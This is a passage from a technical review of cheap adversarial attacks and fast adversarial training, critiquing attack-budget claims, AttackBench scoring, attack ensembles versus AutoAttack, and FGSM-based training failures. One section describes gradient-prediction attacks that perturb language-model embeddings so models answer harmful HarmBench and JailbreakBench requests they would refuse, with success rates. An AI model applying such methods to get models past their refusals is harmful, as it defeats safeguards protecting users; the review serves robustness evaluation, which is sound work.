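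Hou and colleagues claim in their abstract to achieve comparable performance with only 30% of the original budget, and in the main text they attribute this to λ = 2. However, their table lists 44% for that setting. The only falling threshold that used less than 30% of the operations lowered robust accuracy by five points. By these figures, training needs about 45% of the operations to maintain robust accuracy.

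The reduction in total training time must be smaller still. With seven attack steps, adversarial training takes 16 passes per image, and seven of these are the attack's forward passes. Cutting those seven to 45% saves about four passes, or a quarter of the total. Cutting them to 30% would save about five.

In the last row, the share of operations is exactly one seventh, as expected if the attack had seven steps and the network computed only the first and reused the results for the rest. All seven steps would then follow the same gradient, so the method would amount to training on a one-step attack. The paper doesn't specify which attack was used to measure robust accuracy, which matters because a model trained on weak perturbations may resist PGD through gradient masking.

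### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek and colleagues remove the backward pass from attacks on language models. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker shifts these numbers within a limit so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. This requires access to the model's internals, because users can't enter embeddings through a chat window.

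Let S(x, t) measure how strongly the model favours a target output t, given the embeddings x. FGSM would need the exact gradient of S. Gradient prediction estimates it from a hidden state h(x), meaning the activations at a layer in the middle of the network:

∇ₓS(x, t) ≈ A h(x) + b.

The attack then computes x′ = x + ε · sign(A h(x) + b). The matrix A and the vector b stay the same for all prompts, so the attacker only has to run the network up to the chosen layer and do one matrix multiplication.

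To fit A and b, Ciosek and colleagues run ordinary forward and backward passes on a small set of prompts and record the hidden state and the gradient at each token. They scale every gradient to length 1, because the attack uses only its direction. They also take several FGSM steps from each prompt and record the pairs along the way, so that the training data includes perturbed inputs. They then compute A and b by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

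### What the proof covers

The paper offers a theoretical reason why a linear formula might work. If hidden states and gradients follow a joint normal distribution, the expected gradient for a given hidden state is exactly A h + b, with

A = Cov(g, h) Cov(h, h)⁻¹ and b = μ_g − A μ_h,

where g is the gradient and μ denotes a mean. In one dimension, suppose h has mean 3 and variance 4, g has mean 1, and their covariance is 2. Then A = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so a hidden state of 5 gives a predicted gradient of 2.

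To obtain the normal distribution, the proof assumes an infinitely wide network, a standard idealisation known as the neural tangent kernel regime. It also assumes that the means and covariances are the same at every input, since otherwise each prompt would require its own A and b. Ciosek and colleagues derive this second property for an artificial network whose input layer consists of random sines and cosines, but they acknowledge that the property may not hold after training on a fixed dataset.

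The proof also covers a different situation from the one it is applied to. The normal distribution describes how hidden states and gradients vary across random initialisations of a network, but an attacker has a single trained network and varies the prompt.

A weaker result holds for real models. With means and covariances computed across prompts, the same formula has the smallest average squared error of any linear formula with a constant term. This is true whether or not the distributions are normal, but the error may still be large.

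In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model, the predicted gradient had the right sign for 61% of the embedding values, compared with 50% for guessing. If the score were linear with weights of equal size, 61% of the changes would raise it and 39% would lower it, so the step would achieve 22% of the gain from the exact gradient.

The predictor is also specific to one model, one layer, one attack objective and one kind of prompt. If any of these changes, the attacker may have to refit it.

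### Throughput and missed prompts

Ciosek and colleagues ran the attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing language models, and left out requests that the model answered without an attack. The results for Qwen3-4B depend heavily on the choice of measure.

| Attack | Gradient | Success rate | Prompts per second | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Exact | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 |
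| | Predicted | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |
| PGD, 2 steps | Exact | 16.5% | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| | Predicted | 6.5% | 30.8 | 2.00 |
| PGD, 5 steps | Exact | 32.4% | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| | Predicted | 6.5% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Exact | 35.6% | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| | Predicted | 3.9% | 6.3 | 0.25 |

With predicted gradients, FGSM succeeds about half as often but processes nearly twelve times as many prompts per second, so it produces 532% more successes per second. Dropping the backward pass alone would probably make a step only two or three times as fast, so most of the speedup must come from stopping the forward pass early.

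More steps help only when the gradients are exact. With predicted gradients, ten steps do no better than one, and Ciosek and colleagues suspect that this is because the prediction errors compound from step to step. In the ten-step attack, predicted gradients succeed only a ninth as often as exact ones, but they still produce more successes per second (0.25 versus 0.18).

Successes per second may be a useful measure for producing training data, but a test of a defence uses a fixed list of prompts. The success rates here are consistent with a list of 309 prompts. FGSM with predicted gradients gets through that list in about five seconds and succeeds on 21 prompts, and running it again would find the same 21. Exact PGD takes about ten minutes and succeeds on 110.

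A tester who chose the attack with the most successes per second would therefore save ten minutes but miss at least 89 prompts on which the model can be made to comply. The model would appear to withstand attack on 93% of prompts, although the results from exact PGD put the true figure at 64% at most.

Successes per second also leaves out the time needed to check whether an attack succeeded. The timings cover only computing the perturbation, but the model must then write a reply, and a judge, usually another language model, must assess it. If the reply and assessment together take more than about 0.2 seconds per prompt, exact FGSM yields more confirmed successes per second than the predicted version. At one second per prompt, exact PGD with five steps yields 0.16 confirmed successes per second, compared with 0.11 for exact FGSM and 0.07 for predicted FGSM.

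### Results on other models and prompts

Predicted gradients again raised throughput and lowered the success rate on the other two models in the HarmBench test. FGSM's success rate fell from 24.5% to 11.6% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 18.6% to 15.4% on Llama-2-7B. For ten-step PGD, it fell from 72.1% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.3% to 15.4% on Llama-2-7B.

The results were worse on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Ciosek and colleagues used 50 of its prompts per model. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B, all six attacks with predicted gradients failed on every prompt, while exact PGD with ten steps succeeded on 30% and 26%. The paper reports a margin of error of zero for the failed attacks, because resampling a list of failures produces only failures, but a method with a true success rate of 6% would still fail on all 50 prompts about one time in twenty.

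On Qwen2.5-3B, a one-step attack under the l2 norm succeeded on 22% of the JailbreakBench prompts with predicted gradients and 8% with exact ones. This may be partly because Ciosek and colleagues chose the perturbation limit to maximise successes per second with predicted gradients. The exact gradient also maximises only the score for a target output, which isn't the same as getting a harmful reply. In a related test on HarmBench, a predictor fitted on JailbreakBench prompts matched the exact gradients less closely than one fitted on HarmBench prompts, but its attacks succeeded more often (20.7% against 12.6%).

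Predicted gradients seem safer when they are used only to suggest candidates. When Ciosek and colleagues attacked the words of a prompt instead of its embeddings, they used the predictor only to generate possible replacements and chose among them using the exact loss. Success rates hardly changed.

### The cost of fitting the predictor

Fitting the predictor requires the backward passes that the attack later avoids. For the one-step l2 attack on Qwen2.5-3B, it took between 159 and 260 seconds. The longer time is for 80 HarmBench prompts with 20 additional steps from each, which comes to 80 × 21 = 1,680 exact gradients. The number of attacked examples at which the predictor has repaid this time is

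N = T_fit / (t_exact − t_predicted),

where the denominator is the time saved per example. Ciosek and colleagues put N between 1,280 and 2,113. The HarmBench test set has only 320 prompts, so the predictor never repays its cost in a single test. The exact attack would take about 40 seconds on the 294 prompts that Qwen2.5-3B initially refused, while fitting and running the predictor takes more than four minutes.

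These numbers are for attempts, not successes. If fitting also took 260 seconds for Qwen3-4B, FGSM with predicted gradients would have as many successes as exact FGSM after about 310 seconds, some 200 each. By then, the predicted-gradient version would have used nearly 3,000 different prompts.

Adversarial training needs far more examples than that, so fitting the predictor once would add relatively little computation. But every training update changes the model, and a predictor fitted to the old weights gradually becomes less accurate. The paper includes no adversarial training, so it is unknown how often a developer would have to refit the predictor. It is also unknown whether the resulting examples would make a model more robust, since training on one-step attacks can fail even with exact gradients.

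A tester could also use the predictor as a filter, as AutoAttack uses its first attack, and run exact PGD only on the prompts that survive. On Qwen3-4B, this would remove 21 of the 309 prompts from the PGD run and save a little over half a minute, much less than the time it takes to fit the predictor.

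## Benchmarks that give every attack the same budget

Hou and colleagues measured efficiency in recomputed operations, and Ciosek and colleagues in successes per second. Each measure suits the method that the group proposed, but neither can be compared directly with the pass counts in other papers. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to give attacks from different papers the same maximum number of passes through the model and the same measure of success. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attack developers' own code. The first version dates from 2024 and the revised version from 2025.

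The comparison is more independent than the tests in the attack papers, but not entirely, because members of the team also developed σ-zero, DDN, ALMA and FMN, and two of them wrote AdvLib, one of the six libraries. σ-zero came first under the l0 norm and DDN under l2, and many of the best implementations came from AdvLib. The code is public, so others can check the results. The benchmark includes none of the newest fast attacks: SuperDeepFool, the minimum-margin attack, MALT, PMA, A³ and CR.

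### A cap of 2,000 passes

AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass for each image. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient for any input, so the attack can keep running but gets no further information. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation found during the run. Some implementations return only their last perturbation, which may be larger than an earlier one. Almost all attacks run with their default settings.

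AttackBench runs each fixed-limit attack at a series of limits to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. Under the l-infinity norm, the limit starts at 1/255 and doubles until the attack succeeds. If the attack fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, the next limit is 6/255, and the search keeps halving the interval in this way. The series has ten limits, which leaves PGD 200 passes, or 100 steps, for each.

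The targets are nine networks. Five classify CIFAR-10 images: an undefended one, one with a certified defence, two adversarially trained ones, and one that uses k-winners-take-all, the defence whose gradients misled several parts of AutoAttack. The other four, one of which is undefended, classify ImageNet photographs.

### The optimality score

For each image, the reference distance is the smallest that any implementation in the benchmark found. These distances give a reference robustness curve, which reaches zero at some limit ε₀. Let A be the area under an attack's own robustness curve between 0 and ε₀, A* the area under the reference curve, and ρ the model's accuracy on unchanged images. Cinà and colleagues define the attack's optimality on that model as

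(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

The product ρε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. An attack therefore scores 0% if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀, and 100% if it matches the reference on every image. The overall score is the average across models.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and an attack finds these distances, in units of 1/255:

| Image | Reference distance | Attack's distance |
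|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |

Here ε₀ is 4. The area under each curve equals the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The reference area is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and the attack's is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3. The score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%.

An attack's score depends on the other attacks in the benchmark. If somebody adds an attack that finds distances of 1, 1, 1 and 2, ε₀ falls to 2 and the old attack's score drops to 33%, although its perturbations have not changed.

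The score also depends heavily on the most resistant image. Suppose the fourth image had distances of 40 and 80 instead of 4 and 8. Then ε₀ would be 40, and the attack would score 97%, even though it did no better on the other three images. At a limit of 4/255 it would still leave robust accuracy at 50%, compared with 25% for the reference. An attack can therefore score close to 100% and still greatly overestimate robust accuracy at the one limit a tester cares about.

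### What the cheap attacks scored

The table gives averages over the five CIFAR-10 models. Success rates count perturbations of any size, so a working attack should come close to 100%. The figures for targeted APGD's passes and for the trust-region attack come from averaging the paper's results for individual models.

| Norm | Attack | Passes per image | Success rate | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
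| l-infinity | APGD, targeted | 1,210 | 100% | 97.6% |
| | PGD (AdvLib) | 1,990 | 100% | 93.2% |
| | Trust region | 110 | 99% | 80% |
| | FGSM | 60 | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| | DeepFool | 257 | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| | Brendel and colleagues' attack | 941 | 42.9% | 32.0% |
| l2 | DDN | 1,996 | 100% | 92.9% |
| | DeepFool | 511 | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| | Brendel and colleagues' attack | 660 | 38.3% | 30.9% |
| l0 | σ-zero | 1,998 | 100% | 98.4% |
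| | VFGA | 406 | 94.4% | 80.2% |

FGSM computes a perturbation in two passes, but AttackBench has to run it at many limits and check each result. These runs take 40 forward and 20 backward passes, which suggests 20 limits, although the paper describes ten.

The trust-region attack, from 2018, is a better example of an attack that needs few passes but is still fairly strong. It adjusts the length of each step according to how well a linear approximation predicted the effect of the last one. On the CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training and additional data, it took 65 passes and scored 91.4%, while FGSM took 60 and scored 60.3%. The number of passes can't explain that difference, though both attacks scored well below targeted APGD's 99.8% on the same model.

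DeepFool almost always fools the model, so its low score must come from perturbations that are larger than necessary. This agrees with Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' finding that it overshoots the decision boundary and approaches it at a slant. Its scores also vary widely between models. Under the l-infinity norm, it scored 79.5% on the certified network and 0.9% on the k-winners network.

Brendel and colleagues reported that their attack came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, yet it came last in two of these rankings. The likely reason is that the available implementations often fail to start. The attack has to begin from a misclassified image, and the developers' own code crashes unless every image has such a starting point. In AttackBench, Foolbox's version averaged between 0 and 23 backward passes on four of the five models under the l-infinity norm, so it hardly ever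 used gradients. On the fifth model it averaged 634 backward passes, fooled the network on 92% of images and scored 90.7%. The low rankings therefore don't test the original claim about speed.

There is also a problem with the scores of the weakest attacks. The appendix lists a version of APGD, from the TorchAttacks library, that made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it cannot have computed any perturbations and should score 0%. Its listed scores under the l-infinity norm range from 56% to 66% and average 61.3%, only 1.6 points below FGSM's. On the undefended network it scores 66% with a success rate of 5.2%, while Brendel and colleagues' attack scores only 3.9% despite a higher success rate of 7.7%. The scoring code probably handles complete failures incorrectly, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Attacks that succeed on nearly every image should not be affected,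 so the top of the ranking is more trustworthy than the order of the weakest attacks.

VFGA, which changes only a few input values, stops as soon as it succeeds. It tests about 21 candidate images for each gradient it computes, so nearly all its passes are forward passes. On CIFAR-10 under the l0 norm, it used a fifth as many passes as σ-zero. On ImageNet, its average rose to 972 passes, its success rate fell to 63.6% and its optimality to 71.2%, while σ-zero reached 99.8%. Stopping early saves the most passes on images on which the model is easy to fool, and a tester who tried VFGA only on small images would overestimate its speed and strength.

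Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the best attacks normalise the gradient, so the length of a step does not depend on the gradient's size. They also observe that the top-ranked attacks all change their step size as they run. They did not test these features separately. PGD's 93.2% suggests that a plain attack can do well against most of these models if it has enough passes and a search over limits.

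### The same attack in different code

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. Under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its developers' code and about 26% in another library, ART. ART runs the attack from five random starting points by default, while the original code uses one. With five starts, testing each perturbation limit can take up to five times as many passes, so the attack may reach the cap on passes before it has tried small limits. The extra starts would probably have helped in a test at a single limit with no cap.

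Gaps almost as large appeared on ImageNet. The original APGD scored 36.2% under l2 and 39.1% under l-infinity, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code uses cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. This difference may not fully explain the gap, because under l2 on CIFAR-10 the original scored 92.9% and AdvLib's version 90.8% despite the different default losses. Running AdvLib's version with cross-entropy on ImageNet would show how much of the gap comes from the loss, but they report no such test.

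Other differences waste passes without changing what an attack computes. FAB and Carlini and Wagner's attack need the gradient of the difference between two logits. Some implementations compute each logit's gradient separately and then subtract, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient in one backward pass, so an attack with one forward pass per iteration can run 1,000 iterations under the cap instead of 666.

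TorchAttacks' DeepFool and Foolbox's version of FMN for the l0 norm can both stop with an indexing error. On the benchmark's project page, Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise testers to audit an implementation before relying on it. They add that regulation makes reliable testing more important, since the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet robustness standards.

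### Dividing a budget among attacks

No attack in AttackBench matched the reference on every model, so a combination should do better than any single attack. AutoAttack is one such combination, but its developers fixed how many passes each part gets. *Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, uses the optimality score to set those numbers. Several of its authors also worked on AttackBench.

Scionis and colleagues began with a pool of minimum-norm attacks. They ran each attack once without a target, and they also ran most of them from five random starts and towards each of the nine most probable wrong classes. Each run could take up to 1,000 passes, and they recorded the best distance every ten passes. They could then use these records to calculate how any division of passes would have performed, without having to run the attacks again.

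Their procedure starts with no passes allocated to any attack. At each step, it compares every way of raising one run's allocation to a higher multiple of 100, and makes the increase that adds most to the average optimality per additional pass. It stops when the budget runs out or no increase would improve the average optimality.

For example, suppose 300 passes of attack A would raise the score from 0% to 90%, and 500 passes of attack B would raise it to 95%. A gains 0.30 percentage points per pass and B gains 0.19, so A runs first. If 200 passes of B would then raise the combined score to 94%, and 100 more passes of A would raise it only to 91%, B runs next because it gains 0.02 points per pass and A gains 0.01. This greedy procedure may not find the best division of the budget, but trying every division would be impractical.

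Scionis and colleagues saved the allocation at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger version contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 passes and either reject a weak defence early or continue later.

The allocations don't follow the ranking of single attacks. DDN, the best attack in AttackBench under l2, gets no passes in the l2 ensembles, presumably because the other attacks already find what it finds. Under the l-infinity norm, 3,200 of the first 4,000 passes go to APGD-min, a new version of APGD, and the rest to FMN.

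APGD-min searches for the smallest perturbation in a single run, rather than one run per limit. It sets its first limit from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. After a success it shrinks the limit towards the smallest perturbation found so far, and otherwise it expands it, as FMN does. The step size changes in proportion, so if the limit falls from 8/255 to 6/255, a step of 4/255 becomes 3/255. At APGD's checkpoints, the attack can still halve its step and return to the best adversarial example.

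### Results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 defended models, then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 other models, using 1,000 images per model. The table gives the number of these 13 models on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The standard perturbation limits for l1, l2 and l-infinity are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

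| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 passes | Whole curve, 12,000 | Standard limit, 4,000 | Standard limit, 12,000 | Average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles have the clearest advantage under l2. For one ImageNet model, labelled I3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the ensemble with 4,000 passes, and 15.5% under the ensemble with 12,000.

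Under l-infinity, the most common setting, AutoAttack keeps a small lead at the standard limit. Most of the differences are a few tenths of a point, or a few images out of 1,000. The largest is on ImageNet model I6, where AutoAttack gave 32.2% and the full ensemble 33.1%. Scionis and colleagues point out that they optimised the ensembles for the whole curve, while AutoAttack searches at exactly the standard limit.

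The whole-curve comparison is less certain than the comparison at the standard limit. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits per model and drew straight lines between the results. Where the true curve flattens, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Under the l-infinity norm, many of the differences in optimality are around a tenth of a percentage point, small enough for this error to matter.

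AutoAttack has no l0 version, so the full ensemble can't be compared with it on that norm. The ensemble's l0 optimality ranged from 98.1% to 99.8% across the 13 models, but these scores only measure how close it comes to the complete pool from which it was built.

Which test takes less computation depends on whether the tester wants robust accuracy at one limit or the whole robustness curve. AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, while the ensemble always uses its full budget. Under l1, AutoAttack took between 219 and 3,682 passes per image at the standard limit, fewer than even the smallest ensemble. But the ensemble produces the whole curve. If AutoAttack ran at nine limits that left robust accuracies of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the straight-line estimate would be about 45,000 passes per image.

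### Rankings that change with the limit

The whole curve matters because two defences can rank differently at different limits. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, a defence labelled C19 has a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the standard limit, and C9 has 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger limit, and C9 has slightly more area under its curve (60.4% of the reference area, against 59.5% for C19). C2 also leads C8 at the standard limit, by 73.4% to 62.2%, but C8 has the larger area.

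Scionis and colleagues also repeated AutoAttack's ranking at ten limits. The ranking changed a lot under l2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under l-infinity. The researchers take this as evidence against ranking defences at a single limit.

That conclusion needs some qualification under the l-infinity norm, where they found only one pair of models, I1 and I3 on ImageNet, whose order reversed beyond the standard limit. Most changes in rank must therefore happen at smaller limits, where a model's ordinary accuracy affects its rank more. The usual ranking changes little for a tester concerned with perturbations of 4/255 or more.

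An area also gives equal weight to every perturbation size up to the one at which the last image on the reference curve fails, which may be much larger than the tester cares about. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show where along the curve a defence is strong, and they advise testers to look at the sizes relevant to their use. A reader can do this with a published curve but not with a single score.

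Changing the norm has an even larger effect. C6 ranks first of 20 CIFAR-10 defences under l-infinity, the norm its developers used in training, but 13th under l0, 14th under l1 and 16th under l2. C8, trained against l1 perturbations, ranks first under l1, third under l0 and l2, and 16th under l-infinity.

### The missing compute and the missing attacks

The budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 passes don't include the computation needed to build the ensembles. For l-infinity, the pool has two attacks plus APGD-min with two losses. Each of these four has one basic run, five restarts and nine targeted runs, so the pool takes up to 60,000 passes per image. For 1,000 images and 17 models, that is about a billion passes, the same number as 85 full evaluations with the finished ensemble. Testers who use the published allocations can skip this work, but they would have to repeat it to rebuild the ensembles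 for another kind of data.

Both benchmarks measure attacks against the best result in their own pools, and smaller perturbations may exist, so a score of 99% does not mean that a test finds 99% of all adversarial examples. AttackBench's 97.6% for targeted APGD also cannot be compared with the 99.6% that the full l-infinity ensemble averaged on the 13 models, because the two figures use different references.

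The gap is likely to be widest for defences that mask their gradients, since both pools contain only gradient-based attacks. On AttackBench's k-winners network, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8% under l2, but the reference included no gradient-free search such as Square Attack. On a similar network, Square Attack found many adversarial examples that AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks had missed.

Scionis and colleagues state that their ensembles do not faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. None of their 30 defences uses k-winners-take-all, which masks gradients, so the comparison with AutoAttack shows little of the benefit of Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack designed for such defences. Black-box attacks could be added to the pool, since the method needs only a distance for each image. Until then, a tester could run Square Attack on the images where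 the ensemble fails.

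## Models trained on one-step attacks

Adversarial training changes the model in response to the attack, so training with a weak attack can produce a model that resists that attack but not stronger ones. In the benchmarks, a weak attack gives a misleading score but doesn't change the model.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

One formula expresses both nested problems of adversarial training, with θ for the network's weights:

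minimise over θ: Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

Each step of the attack used to approximate the inner maximum adds one gradient computation to every weight update, so training with FGSM takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, and training with seven-step PGD takes eight times as much. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images at 105 seconds with PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM, close to the expected ratio of four. The difference matters more for larger datasets. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes PGD training on ImageNet with 53 workers, each with its own graphics processor.

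The attack follows the gradient of the network being trained, so every weight update also changes the attack. An update can make the network more robust by lowering the loss throughout the allowed region, or it can change the gradient so that the attack finds a less harmful perturbation.

In the earlier masking example with a single input value t, these outcomes can be far apart. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The original image has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. The loss is 0.85 at t = −8, but FGSM moves to t = 8, where it is only 0.10. FGSM training would therefore use the lower loss, as if the model had almost nothing left to learn from this image.

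### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial examples. When they generated these examples with FGSM, the network correctly classified 76.6% of unchanged images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had perturbed by 8/255. A competent attack could not raise accuracy, because the attacker would do better by leaving every image unchanged.

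They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network may be able to detect the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the correct label.

However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack does not use the correct labels. It suggests that after training on one-step attacks, a step meant to raise the loss can lower it, as happens in the example above.

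Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label, but their own results show that this is not enough. The table gives accuracy at a limit of 8/255 for an ordinary network and for one they trained on the least-likely-class attack. Both classify about 78% of unchanged images correctly.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
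| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten small steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Ten small steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Training almost eliminated the problem as measured by the recommended test, but ten steps towards the same class reduce the trained network's accuracy to 3.0%. Under the other ten-step attack, the trained network is slightly less accurate than the ordinary network.

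### Perturbations that become weaker

A network could resist one-step attacks because it recognises their perturbations, or because training has made the perturbations computed on it less harmful. Tramèr and colleagues tested these explanations by trying the perturbations on other networks. One was an Inception v4 that had no adversarial training and so no chance to learn the pattern. Its error rate was 39.2% on perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% on those computed on the adversarially trained version, which means adversarial training had made the perturbations weaker.

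They also found that the loss from the one-step attack was 19% of the highest loss an iterative attack could find on the ordinary network, and 7% on the one trained on one-step attacks.

Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the perturbations on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so updates to the model being trained can't weaken those perturbations. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But white-box iterative attacks worked about as well as before.

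Tramèr and colleagues also trained on FGSM with a random first step, which had been very effective as an attack. Their digit classifier correctly labelled more than 90% of images under that attack, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

### A random start that worked

Wong and colleagues made this idea work with two changes. Tramèr and colleagues had first moved every input value up or down by half the limit, ε. Wong and colleagues instead drew each starting change uniformly from between −ε and ε. They also took a full gradient step and clipped the total change to the limit. On MNIST, this raised average robust accuracy over ten training runs from 34.6% to 86.2% and almost eliminated the large differences between runs.

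The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
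| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say the method is as effective as PGD training. In this table it is more than four points worse, though it takes less than a fifth of the time.

They also trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD code. Most of that reduction came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from the attack. These two changes also cut PGD training to 17 minutes.

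Since PGD can miss adversarial examples too, two small digit classifiers were checked with an exact solver, which determines for each image whether any allowed perturbation causes an error. With perturbations limited to 0.1, the true robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. PGD had measured 97.5% for the FGSM-trained network, overstating its robustness by 0.7 points. This is the strongest evidence that training on a cheap attack can produce real robustness, but it covers only small networks and a third of the perturbation limit used in training. The solver would have taken too long at the full limit of 0.3.

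### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the CIFAR-10 table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes moderately robust, then loses all its robustness within an epoch or two (one or two passes through the training images). Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured this in a ResNet-18 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

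Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD on this network, since the average PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. Then the shape of the loss near each image changed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit. Gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. During the collapse, the average alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. When the gradient changes this much over a short distance, it is almost useless for predicting how a full FGSM step will affect the loss.

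The same collapse occurred in a network with one layer of four filters, where the cause could be traced. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small amounts of noise. Setting its weights to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. No comparable filter was found in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disagree with Wong and colleagues about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues believed that training needs perturbations of many sizes, whereas plain FGSM moves every value by the full limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every value pushed to the full limit. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so varying the perturbation sizes made no difference.

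Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and the gradient is more accurate over short distances. With a step size α, the root-mean-square change per input value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the formula gives about 7.1/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start should then work equally well, and it did, with a robust accuracy of 45.4% compared with 45.6% for the random start. When α is 2ε, the formula gives the full ε, which fits the zero for the step of 16/255 in the CIFAR-10 table.

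A random start raises the perturbation limit at which FGSM training fails, but does not prevent the failure. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked for limits up to 6/255. With a random start it worked up to 9/255, and robust accuracy at 10/255 was zero.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when its gradients disagree. It adds λΩ to the training loss, where

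Ω = E[1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))]

and η is a random perturbation within the limit. The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Its weight λ was 0.2 at a limit of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. They chose both values on the test images, which may flatter the results slightly.

The table gives average accuracy under PGD over five training runs on CIFAR-10, with the same limit in training and testing.

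| Training | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevents the collapse at both limits, but training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the penalty contains gradients, and the software has to differentiate through their computation. Two-step PGD needs three gradient computations per update, compared with two for FGSM, so at 8/255 it is probably faster than GradAlign and slightly more robust. GradAlign is worth the extra training time mainly at larger limits, where two-step PGD also collapses in some runs.

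Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on their models to rule out gradient masking. It lowered GradAlign's accuracy from 47.6% to 44.5% at 8/255, a normal difference between PGD and AutoAttack, and from 28.9% to 20.6% at 16/255. They report no AutoAttack result for PGD training at 16/255, so it is hard to say whether the eight-point drop is unusual.

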